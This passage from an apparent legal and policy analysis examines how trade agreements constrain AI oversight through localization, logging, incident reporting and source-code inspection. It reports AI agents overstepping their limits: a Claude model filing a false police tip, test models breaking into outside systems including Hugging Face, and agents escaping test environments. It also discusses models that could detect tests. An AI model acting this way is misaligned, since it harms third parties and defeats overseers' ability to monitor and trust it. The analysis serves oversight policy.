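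Warso and Irion would define public order broadly or drop it as the threshold, and allow higher levels elsewhere. This would shift more contracts to European providers but weaken the EU's defence under the procurement agreement. Their case for publishing the Commission's assessment of each approved country is easier to accept, because publication would make a political favour to an ally harder to hide and give the EU better evidence in a dispute.

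Industry groups make the opposite complaint. On the day of the proposal, CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, called it discriminatory and warned of severe market fragmentation (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). The proposal does discriminate at levels 3 and 4, which exclude companies because of who controls them. Whether that exclusion is justified depends on the foreign laws that come with the ownership. The fragmentation claim is weaker, because France and other countries already have national schemes, and one EU system with mutual recognition should leave a provider with fewer audits to pass.

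CCIA's members would lose sales under the two highest levels, and some public bodies would probably pay more for cloud services. The total cost depends mostly on how far the restrictions spread. If they cover only the tenth of public uses that the Commission expects, the cost should be modest, but it would be many times higher if private companies had to follow them too. Some of the extra money public bodies pay would go to European providers.

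Both criticisms could be right, because the proposal could discriminate sharply against American companies in a few sensitive contracts while barely changing their position in the wider market.

### American rules on government data

The United States applies similar rules to its own purchases. Since 2015, a standard clause in defence contracts has required cloud companies to keep government data in the United States or its outlying areas, unless the data is on the Defense Department's own premises or a contracting officer allows another location in writing. A foreign-owned company that wants to do classified work must also neutralise its owner's influence. In some cases, the owner must hand its voting rights to government-approved American citizens.

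That last rule resembles the EU's levels 2 and 3 but is more flexible. A British company can own an American defence contractor if it gives up enough control. The EU proposal offers an American parent no equivalent route to level 3 unless the EU approves the United States as a whole. The American method would let the EU reach the same aim with less discrimination, but the EU would need officials who could check that such arrangements worked.

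American experience also shows that foreign involvement in running a cloud system can create a problem even if the data never leaves the country. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The engineers sent instructions to "digital escorts", American workers with security clearances who entered the commands but often lacked the skill to judge them. Microsoft said afterwards that it had stopped using engineers in China for this work.

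The American rules are narrower than the EU proposal, because the storage clause covers defence contracts while the EU's level 1 would apply to every public body. But they make it hard for American officials to argue that a government has no legitimate interest in where its own data is or who can access it.

The United States has nevertheless used its ARTs to limit how two partners buy cloud services. El Salvador and Guatemala agreed to accept certification under FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government assesses a cloud service's security once so that all its agencies can rely on the result. Providers avoid repeating a costly assessment in a small country, and ministries there get a thorough check that they might not be able to afford themselves.

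FedRAMP tests security, however, and a provider can pass while remaining subject to the CLOUD Act. If Guatemala later wanted its courts to use only providers free from foreign control, the United States could argue that the new condition deprived the certificate of its value. Guatemala could reply that it accepted the certificate only as proof of security, and that the new condition concerns foreign control. The reply seems sound, but a small government might not want to test it while Washington can raise tariffs. These clauses begin to limit governments' ability to exclude foreign-controlled providers through procurement rules, which most other trade agreements still allow.

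### What public purchasing can do for AI oversight

A government can put all three articles of the sample law into a contract. If British Columbia bought an AI assistant for its social workers, it could require the provider to run the model in Canada, keep the logs there and admit the province's inspectors. Because of the procurement exclusion, Canada would not have to show that remote access was insufficient. It would still have to respect its procurement commitments, which, for example, bar specifications that only a Canadian company could meet.

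A contract can impose stricter terms than a statute easily could. The province could freeze the model version until its own testers had approved an update, require notice of any serious incident within a day, and withhold payment if the provider was late. It could also request access to source code, as provided at level 2 of the EU proposal for security-relevant foreign components. Trade agreements restrict such demands less in contracts than in statutes because a provider that dislikes the terms can decline the contract and still sell to everyone else in Canada.

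Larger buyers also have more bargaining power. A country's hospitals could negotiate terms if they bought together, while a single town would get the provider's standard terms. The EU proposal would let the Commission buy cloud and AI services for public bodies in several member states at once. Private hospitals and banks could use those contracts as a model, since they may want the same logs and testing rights but lack the lawyers to draft the terms.

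Purchasing is much less useful for overseeing AI that companies sell to private users. The Tumbler Ridge shooter used an ordinary ChatGPT account, and no government contract would have covered her conversations. Providers can also build a separate product for the state, as OpenAI did in January 2025 with ChatGPT Gov. Inspecting that version would reveal something about the underlying model, but little about the public version's filters, logs or human reviewers.

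A government could try to use its contracts as leverage by buying only from companies that also give its regulator access to records of their consumer services. The WTO's procurement agreement makes this risky, because conditions for taking part in a tender should concern a supplier's ability to carry out the contract. It also might not work, because a provincial government is a small customer for a company with hundreds of millions of users, and the company could give up the contract.

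Ownership rules have the same limit. A government can require that a domestic company run the model its judges use, but requiring this of every chatbot on the market would breach most of the data clauses. To see what happened in a private user's conversation, the government needs a general law on records, and that law must comply with the trade commitments that do not cover public purchasing.

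## Requiring logs and incident records to be kept in the country

Article 2 of the sample law is a general rule on records that applies to every provider of an advanced model, whoever its customers are. Trading partners would object mainly to the requirement that records be kept in the country, because several governments already have rules similar to the rest of the article.

### What the records contain

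Suppose a user in Vancouver asks an AI agent, a model that can operate other software, to find and book a cheap flight. A full log would hold the conversation, the model version, any filter warnings, the provider's standing instructions and the model's settings. It would also record each tool call, meaning each time the model operated another program, with what it sent and received.

Tool calls matter more as models act for people instead of only answering them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes the ideal record as an auditable chain from the source data through the model's inference and decision to the action and its effect, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. No provider can record all of that alone, since it can log that the model pressed "buy" on a flight, for example, but only the airline knows whether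 it issued a ticket.

An incident record differs from a log. Staff usually write it afterwards to set out what happened, what they decided and whom they told. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the alleged recommendation to call the police would belong in such a record.

### Four duties that Article 2 runs together

A legislature can require a provider to create logs, retain them for a period, report incidents, and store the records in the country. Only the storage requirement directly engages an anti-localization clause, because a provider can meet the other three without keeping data in the country. Those three are still subject to other trade rules, such as those against discrimination.

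Most arguments for Article 2 actually support the first three duties. An investigator needs the log to exist, needs the company to have kept it, and needs to know that an incident has occurred. If any of these is missing, the server's location makes no difference.

### The rules that governments have adopted

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection law, provide otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on businesses and public bodies that use these systems.

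None of these three articles applies yet, because a late amendment postponed them. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the articles apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, the one on quality management.

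Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. Providers normally have up to fifteen days after becoming aware of the incident, but only ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 is not in the postponed chapter, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are, so it will probably require few reports before December 2027.

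Article 55 is the closest match to the sample law, because it covers the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days and a five-year retention period for incident documentation.

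California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within fifteen days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit but, as amended, does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Neither statute contains a general duty to log what models do for users.

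In a comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and others found that SB 53 and the AI Act define the harms differently. They also found that neither law requires companies to report near misses or has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

India has the only rule discussed here that specifies where logs must be kept. In April 2022 its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, directed companies to keep the logs of their computer systems for 180 days "within the Indian jurisdiction" and to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours of noticing them. Foreign technology companies objected, and within weeks the agency published guidance that companies may also store the logs abroad if they can produce them in a reasonable time. The guidance did not amend the directions, so a company that relies on it depends on the agency's goodwill.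 South Korea's Framework Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and some foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative, but it does not specify where records must be kept.

| Rule | Keeping logs | Reporting incidents | Where records must be | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | At least six months | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | Anywhere | Logging from December 2027 or August 2028 |
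| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Incident documentation | Without undue delay | Anywhere | Since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | No general duty | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Anywhere | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No general duty | 72 hours | Anywhere | From January 2027 |
| India, CERT-In directions | 180 days | Six hours | India, though guidance accepts storage abroad | Since 2022 |

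The Indian directions are a cybersecurity rule that covers AI companies. Schwab and colleagues found that AI reporting duties in the twenty jurisdictions they studied also mostly use channels built for other purposes. A chatbot encouraging a violent user is not a cyberattack, so a rule of this kind could require the provider to keep the relevant log without requiring it to report the incident to anyone.

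### The mirrored copy

A government that wants local records will usually accept a mirrored copy. In *Proposing the Regulation of Local Storage Requirements under the World Trade Organization*, a law thesis from National Taiwan University, Yeh (2024) distinguishes this non-exclusive storage requirement from an exclusive one, under which the only copy must stay in the country.

Even this version requires the firm to "use or locate" a storage device in the country, so it falls under the clause in the CPTPP, the USMCA and RCEP. The clause sets no minimum burden, so it applies even when the burden is small.

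Whether a local-copy requirement restricts transfers under the free-flow clause depends on when the copy must be made. If a provider must store the copy before sending the original abroad, every prompt has to wait until it is saved locally, and that condition limits the transfer. Russia's data law has worked roughly this way since 2015, requiring companies that collect Russians' personal data to record it first in a database in Russia. If the copy may instead follow within a day, the prompt goes abroad as before, and it is hard to find a restriction on the transfer. A government that requires a local copy should therefore allow providers to make it after the transfer.

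States bound only by the GATS have more room to require that a copy of logs and incident records be kept in the country. The market access rule that rules out Article 1 of the sample law does little to prevent such a requirement, because a provider can still supply the whole service from abroad. The national treatment rule is the more serious risk, since a foreign provider has to arrange extra storage that a domestic one probably already has.

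Storing the logs is cheap. If a million users each send ten requests a day, and each log entry takes ten kilobytes, the logs grow by 100 gigabytes a day and reach about 18 terabytes in six months, which fits on one or two hard disks. Images and long agent sessions would multiply this. Security, staff and sorting users by country would cost more than the disks, and a small developer would have to pay for them in every country with such a rule. A panel might well find that a single rule requiring a local copy leaves the conditions of competition unchanged. Yeh considers the GATS inadequate for local storage requirements generally and proposes an explicit restriction in a WTO agreement on electronic commerce, drawing on the regional clauses.

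A country can get much of the benefit without requiring the provider to store records there. The regulator can keep its own copy, at least of incident records, so that the exclusion for government information could apply. Or the law can place the duty on local customers, as in Article 26 of the AI Act. Canada could require hospitals to record what they ask a model and what it answers, while an American provider could sell to them without owning or renting anything in Canada. Placing the duty on customers works poorly for ordinary users, who can't be expected to keep logs on themselves.

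A third method lets the regulator detect tampering. Each day the provider computes a digital fingerprint of its logs, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character, and sends it to the regulator. If the logs later become evidence, the regulator can check them against the fingerprint. The fingerprint reveals none of the users' conversations. However, the regulator can't use it to tell whether the logs were complete when the fingerprint was made, or to force a company to hand them over.

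A government defending a mirrored-copy requirement under the CPTPP's necessity test would have to explain why these methods, combined with access from abroad under the supervisory access test, are not enough. Its best answer is that access can fail if the company refuses, goes bankrupt or is subject to a foreign law that forbids disclosure.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website without being asked to. Anthropic was having the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a tip form. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page. Its instructions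 forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The harm was small, because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

Local storage would not have shortened the delay. The company and the police were in the same country, and the police had their own copy of the message. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's tip records after Anthropic told them about it. Nothing in those records had led them to suspect an AI model.

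A 72-hour reporting deadline, counted from discovery, would have helped a little, because the police would have heard by 1 October, six days sooner. Anthropic would have met a fifteen-day deadline. None of the EU or American rules above would clearly have required a report, because a tip that ended up in a spam folder caused no death, injury or serious damage, and SB 53 covers far more serious events.

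Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew. Deadlines that start at discovery don't shorten that delay, and they slightly reward companies that don't look for incidents. Incidents are also hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search overlooked a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, from January, which the company found in August while preparing files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other case as severe.

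A regulator with a mirrored copy of those transcripts would have had to do the same search while knowing less about how the tests worked. It would have needed its own models and staff, and few AI regulators have either. Checking tool calls as they happened would have been a better remedy. An alarm triggered whenever a model under test submitted a form to a public authority could have caught the tip the same night.

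The case also exposes a gap in the sample law. If the model had sent the tip to the Vancouver police from the same test, a duty to keep the logs of local users in Canada would not have covered the event, because no Canadian user would have been involved. Yet a Canadian authority would have been affected. Article 73 of the AI Act handles this better because it requires the report to go to the state where the incident occurred.

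Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar cases, including one kind in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved but did not publicly name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Incident records can therefore be dangerous, and every extra copy must also be protected.

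### Privacy law and laws that block disclosure

A duty to retain logs can conflict with a duty to delete them. In May 2025 an American judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including those from conversations users had erased. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. A rule requiring logs to be kept for six months would create the same conflict permanently for every user.

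European law limits such rules. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Directive 2006/24/EC, which required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. The court objected that the directive covered people with no connection to serious crime. A duty to keep the full text of everyone's conversations with a chatbot would be harder to defend. The court also criticised the directive for not requiring companies to store the data in the EU, where an independent authority could supervise it. Privacy law can thus support local storage, which trade negotiators tend to treat as protectionism.

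Copying records across borders can also breach foreign privacy law. The EU's data protection decision on Canada covers transfers to companies subject to Canada's commercial privacy law, but not to public regulators. If a Canadian archive included conversations from users in France, the provider could breach EU law. The archive should therefore contain only records of local users and local incidents.

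Some governments go further and forbid disclosure. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. If a Chinese chatbot served Canadians from Chinese servers, its provider could promise the Canadian regulator complete access and then be unable to deliver it. A mirrored copy in Canada would help, because the regulator could read it without China's permission. The CPTPP and the USMCA would not prevent Canada from requiring one, since China belongs to neither. Under the GATS, Canada would have to avoid treating Chinese suppliers worse than similar ones from other countries, so the rule should depend on whether access works rather than on the provider's nationality.

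A foreign law that blocks disclosure should not automatically excuse a company from handing over records. In a 1987 case involving a French aircraft maker, the US Supreme Court held that a French law of this kind did not remove an American court's power to order the company to produce evidence. Courts weigh how important the documents are and which country's interests would suffer. A regulator could weigh similar factors, and also ask whether the company chose to store the records where it knew it couldn't release them.

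Regulators could avoid some of these conflicts by sharing incident reports, but few have arrangements to do so. The World Internet Conference lists cross-border exchange of risk information and joint exercises among the most evident gaps in the 24 countries it assessed. For example, a report filed in California might describe a flaw that affects Canadian users, but Canada's regulator would have no right to see it.

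### A redraft of Article 2

The redraft below makes local storage a last resort and puts the weight on finding and reporting incidents.

1. A provider of an advanced model must log the model's requests, outputs, tool calls, version and filter events, and keep the logs for six months. It must keep incident records, including decisions not to act, for five years. It may store both in any country.
2. The provider must check its logs for signs of serious incidents, including logs of its own tests if the model could reach outside systems. It must file its method with the regulator.
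3. The provider must report a serious incident within 72 hours of having reason to suspect it, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. The duty applies if the harm occurred in the country or was likely to occur there, wherever the user and the server were. The provider must also warn the person or body affected, unless the regulator asks it to wait.
4. With the report, the provider must send the regulator the incident record and preserve the related logs. The regulator needs a judge's approval to read private conversations, except in an emergency.
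5. The regulator must have immediate, direct, complete and ongoing access to the other records it needs for supervision. If access fails, for any reason including foreign law, and the provider does not restore it within a reasonable time, the regulator may require a copy in the country or in another country where access works. The requirement ends when access returns.

Paragraphs 1 to 4 do not dictate where the provider keeps its servers, so they should not trigger the anti-localization clauses. The copy that the regulator receives under paragraph 4 is government information. Paragraph 5 is open to challenge, and a government would have to defend it in much the same way as the hosting order in the redraft of Article 1. Only Indonesia's ART should cause less trouble for paragraph 5, because its commitment concerns processing.

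Providers would have fair objections to paragraph 2, because it requires them to search private conversations more systematically and a vague definition of "serious incident" would encourage them to report everything. The regulator should publish a short list of signs to look for and accept minor events in a monthly batch. The false tip would belong in that batch, but the police should be warned about it promptly.

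In the Tumbler Ridge case, paragraph 1 would have required OpenAI to keep a record of its internal review and of why it did not call the police. Paragraph 3 would have required a report soon after the company connected the shooter to the banned account, if not earlier, and a judge in British Columbia could then have ruled on the conversations within days. OpenAI could still have refused and gone to court, but the province could have enforced a specific duty, with a deadline and a penalty, without owning a copy of every other resident's conversations.

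## Inspecting the servers, software and models that run AI

The redraft of Article 2 depends on providers keeping honest records, and a regulator cannot tell from the records alone whether they are honest. Article 3 of the sample law would let the regulator check by giving inspectors access to the infrastructure that runs an advanced model. Inspectors can travel to the servers or log in remotely, so Article 3 does not require local servers and mostly avoids conflict with the data clauses. It conflicts mainly with the source-code clauses, and how seriously depends on what the inspectors ask to see.

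### What inspectors would examine

Suppose a provider has told Canada that it fixed a dangerous fault in its chatbot, and Canadian inspectors want to check. They would ask:

- Which model version is answering? Providers often run several versions at once and try out updates on a small share of their users.
- On which machines? A provider may rent capacity from several cloud companies, so the cluster that inspectors visit may handle only part of the Canadian traffic.
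- With what safeguards? Filters and standing instructions can differ between products, and a provider can loosen a filter for one business customer.
- Who can change any of this? Inspectors would want to know which people and programs can load new weights, edit the instructions or read conversations, and when they last did so.

Inspectors could test the model through its interface, as a customer would, or use a remote account that shows the provider's settings and access records. They could also visit the site in person, or ask for the source code or the model's weights.

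| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing through an interface | How the model answers on a given day | Whether other users get the same version and filters |
| Remote access | Settings, versions in use and who changed them | Machines and records that the provider leaves out |
| Site visit | Whether machines and records match the provider's account | Changes after the visit |
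| Source code | How requests reach the filters and the logs | How the model itself behaves |
| Model weights | What the model can do without its filters | How the provider runs it in practice |

Testing can mislead a regulator if the product detects the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American laboratory tests for years because their software detected the test and cut emissions. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found that emissions were higher on the road than in the laboratory, without reading any code, and the company admitted the deception in September 2015. An AI provider could similarly route requests from a regulator's account to a more careful model. Testers can reduce this risk by using ordinary accounts under other names, but then they see only what ordinary users see.

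Reading the source code would have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, but it reveals less about an AI model, because most of the model's behaviour comes from its weights. The code that runs a model mainly loads the weights and multiplies numbers. The code around it is more useful to inspectors, who might find that some requests bypass a filter or are never logged. Reading the weights reveals little, so inspectors who had them would run the model on their own machines. They could, for instance, retrain it until it stopped refusing requests, then see what it could help a criminal do.

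Inspectors can therefore answer most of their questions without seeing source code or weights. That helps Article 3 considerably, because the trade clauses restrict requests for source code and weights much more than other requests.

### What the source-code clauses forbid

The clauses respond to governments that demanded technology in exchange for market access. Brookings notes that some countries require access to source code as a condition of doing business, and that the US Trade Representative treated such demands as part of forced technology transfer in China. Software companies feared that a government would pass their code to a domestic rival.

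USMCA Article 19.16, in the text from Global Affairs Canada, bars a member from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a person of another member, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for the software's import, distribution, sale or use. Site visits, interface tests and access records normally don't involve source code or such algorithms. Requests for server settings and access rules are less clear, because many companies now write these as code. An inspector can avoid the problem by asking for a list of who has access instead of the files that grant it.

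The location of the server may also matter. If a provider serves Canadians from Oregon, its server software never enters Canada. The provider could argue that Canadians use the software remotely, but a panel might find that they use only the app on their phones in Canada. Article 1 would require the provider to bring the server software into the country, where the clause would clearly protect it. A government that demanded both local hosting and source code would therefore weaken its own case for obtaining the code.

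Article 14.17 of the CPTPP protects less software but gives regulators less explicit room. Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* reproduces the text, which covers only "mass-market software", excludes software used for critical infrastructure and does not mention algorithms. DFAT's *Chapter Summary* (2016) describes the article as protecting Australian suppliers who import or distribute software in a partner country, which suggests that the drafters had packaged products in mind. A chatbot app with millions of users easily counts as mass-market software, but the code on the provider's servers is harder to classify because the provider never sells it.

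Where the CPTPP clause applies, it has no exception for inspections, so a Canadian inspector who needed the code of a Japanese chatbot app would have to rely on the general exceptions. The clause does allow governments to require changes to source code so that software complies with the law, and it does not affect terms in commercial contracts. Members' lists of non-conforming measures also apply to this clause, according to the text on the Belt and Road Portal.

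The EU's agreement with the UK forbids demands for source code whether or not they are a condition of sale. However, it lets courts, competition authorities, and regulators enforcing online safety laws obtain code, and a law on dangerous chatbots should count as an online safety law. The EU's 2022 agreement with New Zealand also lets regulators see code before or after a product goes on sale, to check that it complies with the law. Neither RCEP nor the GATS has a source-code clause.

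### The wider ban in the American reciprocal agreements

All ten ARTs contain a broader ban, according to the texts quoted by CCIA. The partner may not make American companies hand over, or give others access to, a particular technology, a production process, their source code or any "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business.

The wording resembles a rule in the investment chapters of the CPTPP and the USMCA, under which a government may not make an investor transfer technology or proprietary knowledge "to a person in its territory". That rule stops a government from handing an investor's secrets to a local company, but probably does not stop a regulator from looking at them. The ARTs add "provide access to" and do not specify a recipient, so as written they also cover access by inspectors.

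Regulators and courts may still obtain source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The USMCA has the same exception. In the ARTs, though, the exception is much narrower than the ban. Read literally, it lets an Indonesian regulator investigating an American chatbot demand a filter's code but not a confidential report on how well the filter works, because the report is proprietary knowledge, not source code.

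Indonesia could argue that an order to one company during an investigation is not a condition for doing business, and that a regulator who may see the code must also be allowed to see less sensitive documents. Both arguments are reasonable, but the American reading would probably prevail, as with the other ART clauses. Like most ART duties, this one binds only the United States' partner. In Taiwan's agreement, the two sides merely affirm that American authorities have no such measures in place against Taiwanese persons.

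Malaysia's agreement has the broadest exceptions. Malaysia may require access to software for critical infrastructure when needed to keep that infrastructure working, and the ban does not apply to its prudential measures. Bangladesh's ban covers only involuntary transfers. CCIA writes that most of the agreements exclude government procurement from the ban, but of the ten articles it quotes, only those of Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador, Indonesia and Malaysia do so. A ministry in Guatemala or Jordan that wanted to see code under a purchasing contract would therefore have a weaker legal position than one in Indonesia.

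### Routine inspection, approval before release and continuous monitoring

No panel has interpreted the carve-out for a "specific" investigation, inspection or examination. A regulator should be able to ask for code during a routine inspection, as long as it names the company, the software and the question it wants to answer. The narrowest reading would require a suspected breach, but the carve-out lists inspections and examinations separately from investigations, and American bank supervisors use "examination" for their regular reviews of healthy banks. The words "preserve and make available" also let the regulator order a provider to keep a retired version of its software.

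A law that required every provider to file its source code before release would be much harder to defend. It would make access to code a condition of sale, which the clause forbids, and if each filing counted as a specific examination, little would remain of the ban. Negotiators can permit checks before sale, as they did in the New Zealand agreement. The USMCA countries did not, although such checks exist in North America. Nevada has long required the makers of slot machines to submit source code before it approves a new device. If that rule were challenged for its effect on a Canadian manufacturer, the best defence would probably be the exception for public morals.

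Canada could make approval a condition of release without requiring access to code. It could require a provider to pass tests through an interface, and the regulator could run the tests itself. The USMCA's source-code clause would not apply, though Canada would have to publish clear criteria and apply them equally to Canadian models.

Continuous access to source code does not fit the carve-out either, because it is not tied to a specific question and has no end date. Continuous monitoring of a service is different because it can use logs, version records and repeated tests. Article 3 gives inspectors access to infrastructure with no limit on time or purpose, and it needs to distinguish between these kinds of access.

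### Whether model weights are source code

Source code is a set of instructions that people, or increasingly AI models, write in a programming language. An AI model's weights are numbers that a program reads, so in ordinary usage they are not source code.

Model weights could count as an algorithm, which the USMCA defines as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". A provider would argue that the weights determine every step the model takes from question to answer, and that the code produces nothing useful without them. It would add that the weights are its most valuable secret, so a clause written to protect valuable secrets should cover them.

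A USMCA panel would probably find that a model's weights are not an algorithm protected by the agreement's source code clause. A model with random weights produces nonsense but runs the same sequence of steps, so the weights are values that the steps use. The clause also protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and the weights are in a separate file. The EU's rules on evaluating models list access to source code and access to weights separately, which supports the distinction but does not bind a USMCA panel. Still, a government should not rest its whole inspection regime on this point, because a panel that focused more on the clause's purpose could decide the other way.

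Classifying model weights has opposite effects under the two groups of agreements. If weights are neither source code nor an algorithm, the USMCA clause does not protect them and Canada may demand them. Under the ARTs, they would still be proprietary knowledge, so the ban would cover them, but the exception for regulators would not apply. An American provider would therefore benefit if weights counted as an algorithm in Canada but not in Indonesia.

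| Agreement | What governments may not demand | When regulators may see source code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | For a specific inspection or similar proceeding | Probably outside the ban |
| CPTPP | Source code of mass-market software | Under the general exceptions | Probably outside the ban |
| EU–UK | Source code | Under online safety laws, among others | Probably outside the ban |
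| ARTs | Source code, technology and other proprietary knowledge | For a specific inspection or similar proceeding | Probably banned, with no clear exception |
| RCEP | No ban | No limit | No ban |

### The EU's power to evaluate models

The EU has gone furthest in writing powers to inspect general-purpose models into law, and it has no digital trade agreement with the United States that would limit the use of those powers against American companies. Its AI Act covers companies that place such models on the EU market, wherever the companies are established, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

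The European Commission's AI Office normally begins by asking for documents. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the EU AI Act's panel of up to 60 outside experts can also ask the AI Office to do this if a third of its members agree, though the AI Office may refuse.

The AI Office can evaluate a provider's model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must first consult a board of member states' representatives, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing and safeguards. The Commission can then request access through an interface or other technical means, "including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines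 for refusing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the detailed rules in July 2026. The Commission may ask for access to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the system's state during use, which evaluators may also modify. It may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The access has to suit the aims of the evaluation, so the AI Office could not justify demanding the weights to check a date in a document. Providers may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, such as an interface too slow to run thousands of tests.

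The Commission can order the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This weakens one argument for local hosting, that a regulator with its own server can test a model without showing the provider its questions. The Commission can order the same secrecy on the provider's machines abroad, but it relies on the provider to comply.

Another provision lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. Article 92 refers to technical means of access, however, so officials probably could not use it to enter a data centre uninvited.

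The regulation protects providers' secrets in several ways. Outside evaluators must promise confidentiality and maintain security protocols, and the Commission must consider any contracts those evaluators had with AI providers in the previous twelve months. If a company facing a fine wants to see the Commission's full file, which can include rivals' secrets as evidence, a small number of its outside lawyers and experts may read the unredacted documents, but its employees may not.

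Canada has agreed to restrictions on such powers, but the EU has not agreed to any that cover American companies. The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because each EU request concerns one model, states a purpose and sets a deadline. A Canadian request in the same form should fit the USMCA's exception.

The AI Office may be short of staff for this work. Before the enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

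### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel, at a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in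 environments they cannot break out of.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

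The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and lawyers doubt that it does. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's argument looks stronger if the model was already on sale or shares its weaknesses with a product that was. But a regulator should not have to prove this before it can ask how an agent got out. Article 3 has a similar gap if "runs an advanced model" means only running it for customers.

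### Critics and defenders of the clauses

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, wants trade agreements to contain no source-code clauses. Its paper *Digital Trade Agreements* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2025) argues that the clauses in the EU's agreements with Singapore and South Korea could obstruct the AI Act, despite exceptions that in theory let public authorities see code. If negotiators insist on a clause, the paper recommends that it unambiguously guarantee regulators' access. Irion, a critic of the EU's cloud proposal, argued in a 2021 study for German consumer organisations that a source-code rule would narrow the EU's freedom to regulate AI.

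The immediate threat to the AI Act seems modest. The agreements with Singapore and South Korea do not protect American developers, and the Commission's requests are specific enough to fit a typical carve-out. EDRi's stronger argument is that a legislature might later decide it needs standing access to some kinds of code, and trade agreements are hard to amend.

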